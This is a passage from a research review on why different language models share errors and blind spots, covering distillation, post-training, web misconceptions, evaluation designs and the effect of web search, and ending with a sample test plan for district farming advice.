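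The study also reports that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and concludes that the models collectively know the answers. But if 15 models guessed at random, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time. Models that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, which is more worrying for anyone who compares models. The chance level depends on how the team calculated this figure. If it is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, random guessing would produce 67% when two models fail and 100% when only one does.

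### Other rival causes and how to recognise them

Some models favour a particular answer letter when they don't know the answer. Two models that both favour "A" will then choose the same wrong option without sharing any belief about the subject. Moving the options to different letters reveals this, because a model that holds a false belief will still choose the same option under its new letter. Letter preference can't explain all the agreement. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found in a small exploratory check that models from different providers shared confident errors more often than their letter habits predict. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, modelled the answers of 189 models while allowing for each one's preference for certain positions. They predicted new answers better when their data included which wrong option a model had chosen,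 not just whether it was wrong.

Models may also share errors because their later training is similar. After learning from general text, most models are trained on instructions and human preferences, and developers may use similar methods and have similar ideas of a good answer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose more steeply with accuracy in models with this later training. Hossain and colleagues tried to produce the effect by training three small models on preferences, but the models' error correlation fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. That training lasted only 100 steps on about 200 examples, so the result is weak evidence about what months of training do to a frontier model. A better test would compare several developers' models before and after later training. If a gap in the web text causes an error, the models should share it before later training begins.

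Models can also copy mistakes from each other, because developers often train one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that if the teacher is systematically wrong, a student that matches its outputs learns the error however many examples it gets. The paper mentions OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek used ChatGPT as a teacher. In particle physics, *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) found that two classifiers of different designs made almost the same predictions after learning from the same teacher.

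Whether a student model picks up its teacher model's mistakes depends on the training method. In *ErrOPD* (2026), a teacher wrongly cut lists short in about 2% of its outputs. One training objective, which penalises the student for leaving out anything the teacher might write, passed on about two thirds of these errors. Another, which mainly penalises the student for writing what the teacher wouldn't, passed on none in 6,400 outputs. Researchers can trace copying by looking for a peculiar mistake that appears in one company's model and later in another's. Kim and colleagues found a possible case in a Google model and one from the company Writer, which chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, though neither company had announced a link between them.

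In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) provide indirect evidence for causes of this general kind. They measured how similarly 38 models write by compressing together their answers to open-ended prompts. Models that wrote more alike also gave the same wrong answers more often on ten unrelated tests, even after they controlled for accuracy and similarity of meaning. The relationship was modest (a correlation of about −0.22 between difference in writing and shared error). Similar training or copying could produce this relationship, but a gap in one subject would not obviously do so.

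Finally, models can learn a misconception from the web if many pages repeat it and few correct it. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters overestimated much the same kinds of events as the models later did (a correlation of 0.87). The correlation rests on only five categories and could be chance, but it fits the idea that models learn people's mistakes. Counting the pages that support the false answer and those that support the true one would distinguish a common misconception from a missing fact.

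### Two results that seem to contradict shared gaps

If several questions depend on the same knowledge, models that have it should get all of them right and models with a gap there should get them wrong. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that show this pattern in 24 models' answers to 500 MMLU questions, after allowing for each model's overall skill.

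When Ali reordered the options, the largest pattern followed the answer letters, not the questions. It depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" 81% of the time. Ali then counted an answer as right only if a model gave it in all four arrangements of the options. Very little structure remained, and most of it seemed to come from two pairs of nearly identical models.

This is a useful warning against reading every cluster of errors as a gap in knowledge. But it provides little evidence about blind spots that all models share, because Ali's method analyses differences between models and drops questions that every model gets wrong. The method can also miss gaps that only some models have. In simulations, it nearly always detected a second skill as important as overall skill, but it detected a second skill half as important only about a fifth of the time.

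The other result comes from *Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026), in which 47 people rated how closely ten models' answers to 62 questions matched a reference answer. The correlation between Claude's and Gemini's deviations was only 0.12, which the team takes as a sign of independent errors.

However, the measure also counts a correct answer as a deviation if it differs from the reference, so it is not a correlation of errors in the usual sense. With only 62 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, which includes the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues found for models from different families. Anyone who cites the 0.12 as evidence of independence would also have to explain why the other eight models in the study had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another.

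The same two companies' models can also make very similar errors. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash estimated how strongly different variables affect an outcome, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96 over 34 estimates. Part of this correlation arose because the models tended to misread the task in the same way, giving a variable's effect on its own instead of its effect with the other variables held constant. Removing this mistake lowered the correlation on real data. The error correlation between Claude and Gemini therefore depends on the task and on what counts as an error.

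### The eight cases compared

None of these studies directly tests whether shared gaps explain shared errors, because none compares subjects that the web covers thinly with equally difficult ones that it covers well. Kohli found a substantial correlation (0.39) where no facts were missing, so gaps in the data can't be the only important cause, though they might still be one in the eight cases.

| Case | What is missing | Several frontier models tested? | Same wrong answer, or only failure? | Rival causes excluded? | Did new data help? |
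|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare facts | Details that few pages repeat | Yes, but not on the Arabic facts | Mostly different wrong answers | Partly, by deleting documents | A little; search helps more |
| Obvious things | What everyone takes for granted | Yes | Often the same | No; models often have the fact | Slightly, for counting in pictures |
| Local knowledge | National rules and customs | Yes | Probably the same on many questions | No; some questions are faulty | Yes, for farming advice |
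| Languages with little text | Text, and what people write only in that language | Four models, some small or old | The same, but only one wrong answer was possible | No; the key is doubtful | Not tested on these errors |
| Oral knowledge | Remedies, water management | No | Unknown | No | Not tested |
| Unpublished records | Failed experiments, private decisions | Yes | All failed; sometimes the same choice | No; hints point to poor judgement | Yes, for small chemistry programs |
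| Hands-on know-how | Technique and judgement | Available to users, but not compared | Unknown | Partly; bad advice explains many failures | Yes, for written tutoring |
| Physical skill | Force, touch, corrections by feel | Yes | Mostly failure, often at different tasks | No | Yes, for practised tasks |

The evidence that missing data cause errors is strongest for rare facts. Kandpal and colleagues retrained a model without the relevant documents, and its accuracy fell. But rare facts are also where models seem least likely to give the same wrong answer. They lack many of the same facts, but each makes up a different name or date.

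Tieman and Markou provide a way to measure that difference. They split the rate of shared wrong answers into two factors:

CWA = J × E.

J is the chance that both models are wrong when at least one is, and E is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Suppose two models each get 30 questions wrong, 20 of them in common. At least one model is wrong on 40 questions, so J is 0.5. If they give the same wrong answer to two of the 20, E is 0.1 and CWA is 0.05. If they give the same wrong answer to 18, E is 0.9 and CWA is 0.45. A correlation based only on whether each answer is right or wrong would be the same in both cases.

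When models share ignorance, comparing their answers will usually reveal it. If they share a false belief instead, the comparison makes the user more confident in a wrong answer. Only the shared false belief is a blind spot in the strict sense of an error that comparing models doesn't reveal.

The cases that come closest to shared false belief all involve an obvious default answer. All four assistants in the first car wash test recommended walking. On about half of the knowledge-dark questions from Ghana and Nigeria, many models probably preferred the same wrong option. Four models all got the same 172 questions about scripts wrong, and the most common mistake was to assume that a little-known script is used for religion.

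Missing data may be only half of the explanation. Something must also lead a model to the wrong answer, and that may be common web text, such as advice to walk short distances or descriptions of famous sacred scripts. Two developers' corpora could then contain the same general pattern and both lack the exception, as with the island ferry. Adding the exception to one corpus might correct the model trained on it, and comparing the two models would then reveal the disagreement.

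Even that may not be enough for the car wash question, because models have probably learned that the car has to be there. It could work well for the Ghanaian and Nigerian questions, but only where the question and its answer key are sound. Nobody has collected several models' answers to the same questions about oral knowledge and hands-on know-how, so it is unknown whether they would produce different made-up remedies and techniques or all give the same one that doesn't work.

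## How to test for knowledge that no model has

To test for knowledge that no model has, someone would have to write questions about things that may not be online and get the answers from people who know them, which few test writers do.

### Why common tests miss these gaps

Many question writers start from a web page. For *HyperBrowseComp*, Aji, Ramadhan and colleagues (2026) had fluent speakers of 13 languages write hard questions for models that can search the web. Each writer began with an answer on a public page or in a public video and worked backwards to a question. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 31.7% of the 423 questions right. But every answer was online, so the score doesn't measure knowledge missing from the web. The team also made the test harder by removing 77 questions that models had answered without searching, so the score can't be used to estimate how often models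 fail on ordinary questions.

The result also depends on which kinds of facts are tested. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi et al., 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on all 54 African countries. The model correctly answered 96% of questions about culture and 98% of those about politics, but only 26% of those about official statistics. A tester who asked only about capitals, leaders and landmarks would overestimate how well the model knows Africa.

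Taking a majority vote among models doesn't help much. On the Colombian law questions, Manrique and colleagues found that a vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Giving more weight to the more accurate judges hardly improved the result.

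A model that grades other models' answers can repeat their errors if it has to rely on its own knowledge. This is much less of a problem if it only compares each answer with a local expert's answer.

### Designs that can work

Five designs avoid at least some of these problems.

| Design | What it can detect | What it can't settle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions from local examinations or field records | Facts that models lack, online or not | Whether a failure is a gap or a faulty answer key; know-how that nobody can write down | Local people's time |
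| The same question in two languages | Facts that a model can use in only one language | Whether failure in both means ignorance or a bad translation | Human translators |
| Private records with the outcome withheld | Poor decisions on unpublished cases | Whether the model lacked a fact or judged badly | Access to the records, which are useless for testing once they leak |
| Trials in which people act on the advice | Advice that fails in practice, including for lack of technique | Why it failed, unless someone studies the transcripts | Months of work and many participants |
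| The same questions with web search on and off | Errors that online information corrects | Whether the web lacks the answer or the search missed it | Little, apart from people's time to check the failures |

LabBench used withheld outcomes, and the Active Site trial had people act on the advice. For *NaijaFacts*, Nigerian native speakers wrote 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health statistics in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin, then translated them into English. The team asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States. The table shows the average for eight models.

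| | About the UK or US | About Nigeria |
|---|---|---|
| Asked in English | 49–50% | 20% |
| Asked in Yoruba | 27% | 11% |

Switching from English to Yoruba lowered the models' scores by over 20 points on British and American facts but by only nine on Nigerian ones, presumably because the models knew few Nigerian facts to begin with. Asking them to answer Yoruba questions in English raised the Nigerian score by only 1.9 points, so writing Yoruba wasn't their main difficulty.

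The same question can be much easier to guess for one country than for another, which weakens Afolabi and colleagues' argument that using the same questions makes the country comparison fair. For example, the set includes questions about water and sanitation, and anyone can guess that nearly all British households have clean water. An AI research assistant also found the British and American answers before the native speakers checked them, which may have favoured facts that are easy to find online. The 30-point gap between the countries is probably too large, though these two problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

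The Nigerian figures are also public, mostly in tables inside PDF reports, so the test shows what models don't know but not what is missing from the web.

### How far web search fills the gaps

Running each question with and without search helps show whether the answer is missing from the web or only from the model. If the model is wrong without search and right with it, the web had the answer. If it is wrong both times, the web may lack the answer, the search may have missed the right page, or the model may have misread it. Giving the model a page that contains the answer helps distinguish these causes.

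*Beyond Monolingual Deep Research* (2026) used English questions and a fixed collection of documents in other languages, known to contain the answers. One open model, Qwen3.6-35B, answered 18.4% of the questions correctly when the documents were in languages with plenty of text, and 10.9% when they were in low-resource languages. It found 28.5% of the relevant documents in the first case and 18.0% in the second. The study attributes the lower score mainly to failed searches, since the difference was most visible before the model received the right documents.

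A model may also answer from memory while appearing to search. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reduces this problem by asking about facts from the previous 90 days.

Three studies compared the same models with and without search. *LocalBench* (Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker, 2025) used local news and forum posts for questions about US counties. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) used everyday questions in French, and *MINERVA-Cultural* (2026) used questions about videos from different cultures.

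| Source | Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5% | 56.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 35.6% |
| *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* | Qwen3.5-9B | 47% | 79% |
| *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* | Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 63% |
| *MINERVA-Cultural* | GPT-5 | 42.2% | 44.8% |

Gao and colleagues report that Gemini gained 13.6 points from search, but that figure matches the difference between Gemini 2.5 Flash without search and Gemini 2.5 Pro with it. Comparing the same model with and without search gives a gain of only 4.3 points. GPT-4.1 scored 11.4 points lower when it could search, partly because it declined to answer 7.1% of the questions. Those refusals account for at most 7.1 points of the drop.

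Models also had trouble looking up local culture in *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 1,064 questions written by native speakers of 11 languages. The writers listed at least one web source for every question, so the answers were online. But search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by only four to five points, and it didn't improve DeepSeek V3.2's score. The team found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 questions in other languages, so a model that searches in English will usually miss the answer. In a separate comparison, search raised the score from 21.1% to 25.9%, but translating the questions into English without searching raised it almost as much, to 25.5%. Some of the benefit of search may therefore come from helping the model with the language.

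A model that can use a language may still search poorly in it. *CocoonBench* (2026) tested ten systems on questions that needed evidence in several languages, and the systems often left some of those languages out of their searches. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models drew on less local and less diverse news than search engines did, though it tested older models such as GPT-4o mini.

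More searching may not help either. On the Korean questions in *K-BrowseComp* (2026), GPT-5.5 could search up to ten times, and averaged 9.2 searches when it was wrong and 7.1 when it was right. Harder questions take more searches, which could explain the difference, but changing the limit or the search engine for two other models did not consistently improve their results.

Search can therefore correct many errors on everyday topics, but in these tests it helped much less with local topics, even when the answer was online. None of the models in the table is a current frontier model, so newer models may search better.

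### Two cheaper checks

Two other methods can narrow down where to look before anyone pays for local experts.

Gorbett and colleagues give two models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". Exactly one claim is true, so a model that accepts both must be wrong about one. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, and a tester can detect it without an answer key. In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 such pairs.

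| What the two models accept | Pairs | Shared error visible without a key? |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept the false claim and the true one | 6 | Yes |
| Both accept the false claim, but not both accept the true one | 4 | No |
| They do not both accept the false claim | 90 | No shared error of this kind |

The real rate of false agreement is 10%, and the check proves that it is at least 6%. The check misses the other four pairs. If both models accept "61 is larger than 72" and reject the opposite, their answers are consistent, so without an answer key they look like two correct answers.

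Across tests of open models' written answers, the check caught between 30% and 78% of false agreements after the team corrected for the models' tendency to say yes. It works worst on models that are consistently wrong. Two models that believe the island ferry runs every day will accept that claim and reject its opposite, so the check will miss the error. Finding no contradictions is therefore weak evidence that two models share no false beliefs.

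The two claims must also be exact opposites, such as "This pesticide is legal in Bihar" and "This pesticide is not legal in Bihar." The pair "Sow in June" and "Sow in July" would not work, because both could be good advice.

The second method uses a list of facts that one model doesn't know to predict what another doesn't know. With the Arabic facts, Aijaz and colleagues found that 76% to 99% of the facts on one model's list were also unknown to a model from a different developer. The lists are less useful than these percentages suggest, because the models didn't know most of the facts. If a model doesn't know 80% of them, a list of every fact would be right 80% of the time. The real lists did 4 to 22 percentage points better than a list of every fact would.

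Asking the second model each question once usually works better than borrowing another model's list. When a model got a fact wrong on a single attempt, it didn't know that fact 91% to 97% of the time, 8 to 20 points above the base rate. (These figures are slightly inflated, because that attempt was one of the eight used to decide what the model knew.) A borrowed list therefore makes sense mainly when the second model is expensive to run. It could help to choose which questions experts should check first, but Aijaz and colleagues tested it only on open models and facts from Wikipedia, and it might work less well on facts that were never online.

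### A test plan for farming advice in one district

Suppose an advice service is deciding whether to collect farming knowledge in one rice-growing district. It needs to estimate the share of farmers' questions that neither the web nor any leading model can answer. The numbers below are invented unless they come from a named study.

**Writing the questions.** Interviewers who speak the local language visit 82 randomly chosen villages. In each, they ask eight randomly chosen farmers to name a decision they are unsure about this season. The sample should include new farmers, because experienced farmers don't ask about what they already know. The interviewers add the details an adviser would need, such as the rice variety and planting date. They keep easy and repeated questions, because the aim is to measure what farmers ask. Someone fluent in both languages then translates every question into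 English, and a second person checks the translation.

**Checking the answers.** Two agricultural officers from the district answer each question separately, before they see any model's answer. They give an acceptable range where there is one, such as 55 to 65 kg of urea per hectare. A third expert settles disagreements, using field trials or the official list of approved pesticides where possible. As in Bihar, the experts will probably agree less often on practice than on doses, so some questions will have no settled answer. The service should report these separately and replace them with new questions from the same villages. At ten minutes per answer, the two officers would need about 220 hours in total.

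**Choosing the number of questions.** For a margin of error m with 95% confidence, the number of independent questions is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²,

where p is the share being estimated. The service doesn't know p yet, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest n. For a margin of five percentage points, n is 385.

Questions from the same village aren't independent, because the farmers share soil and pests. With b questions per village and a correlation of r between them, the service has to multiply n by 1 + (b − 1)r, the same correction that Kohli applied to judges. If b is 8 and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7. The service then needs 655 questions, so it visits 82 villages and collects 656. A pilot in a few villages would show whether 0.1 is realistic.

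The correction can be large. In *NaijaFacts*, 81 of the 100 Nigerian questions came from one survey report. If the correlation between them were also 0.1, they would contain only as much information as nine independent questions.

**Running the test.** The service asks three models from different developers every question in both languages, with search on and off, which gives 12 answers per question and 7,872 in total. The models write their answers in full, because multiple choice would make lucky guesses too common. Another model can mark the answers first, using the officers' answers. In *LocalBench*, a model's marks agreed with people's in 96% of 200 cases. People should still re-mark a random sample and recheck the answer key for every question that all three models got wrong.

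If every model still fails with search on, a local speaker spends 15 minutes looking for the answer in their own language and in English. *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) includes a similar step in its instructions for question writers, who search in both languages and record whether the results are any good.

| Result | Questions | What to do |
|---|---|---|
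| At least one model is right without search | 361 (55%) | Choose the best model, or compare several |
| A model is right only with search | 131 (20%) | Turn search on |
| All models fail, but a person finds the answer online | 66 (10%) | Improve the search, or give the model the page |
| All models fail and the person finds nothing | 98 (15%) | Consider collecting the knowledge |

The last row is the one that matters for deciding whether to collect data. Its 95% confidence interval, adjusted for similarity within villages, is about 11% to 19%. Fifteen minutes of searching can't prove an answer is nowhere online, but it is a reasonable standard for a farmer who needs advice this week.

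The service should set its threshold before it sees the results, based on what a wrong answer costs. Suppose farmers in the district ask 30,000 questions a season. At the low end of the interval, about 3,300 of those questions would need knowledge that neither the models nor the web can supply. In Bihar, training on experts' corrections recovered about a third of the facts missing from the model's answers. A similar gain here would improve about 1,100 answers a season. If a wrong answer costs a farmer $5 on average, those improvements would be worth $5,500. Collecting the data would then make sense if it costs less than $5,500 for each season the advice stays valid.

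The service should also count how many of the 98 questions get the same wrong answer from all three models. If most do, telling farmers to compare models won't protect them until the missing knowledge is collected, so collecting it becomes more urgent.

Whoever collects the data should not see the 656 test questions. The service can then use them as held-out data to check whether the new material improved its answers. To find out whether better answers also lead to better harvests, it could give the updated version to a random half of the villages and compare their yields with those of the other half.
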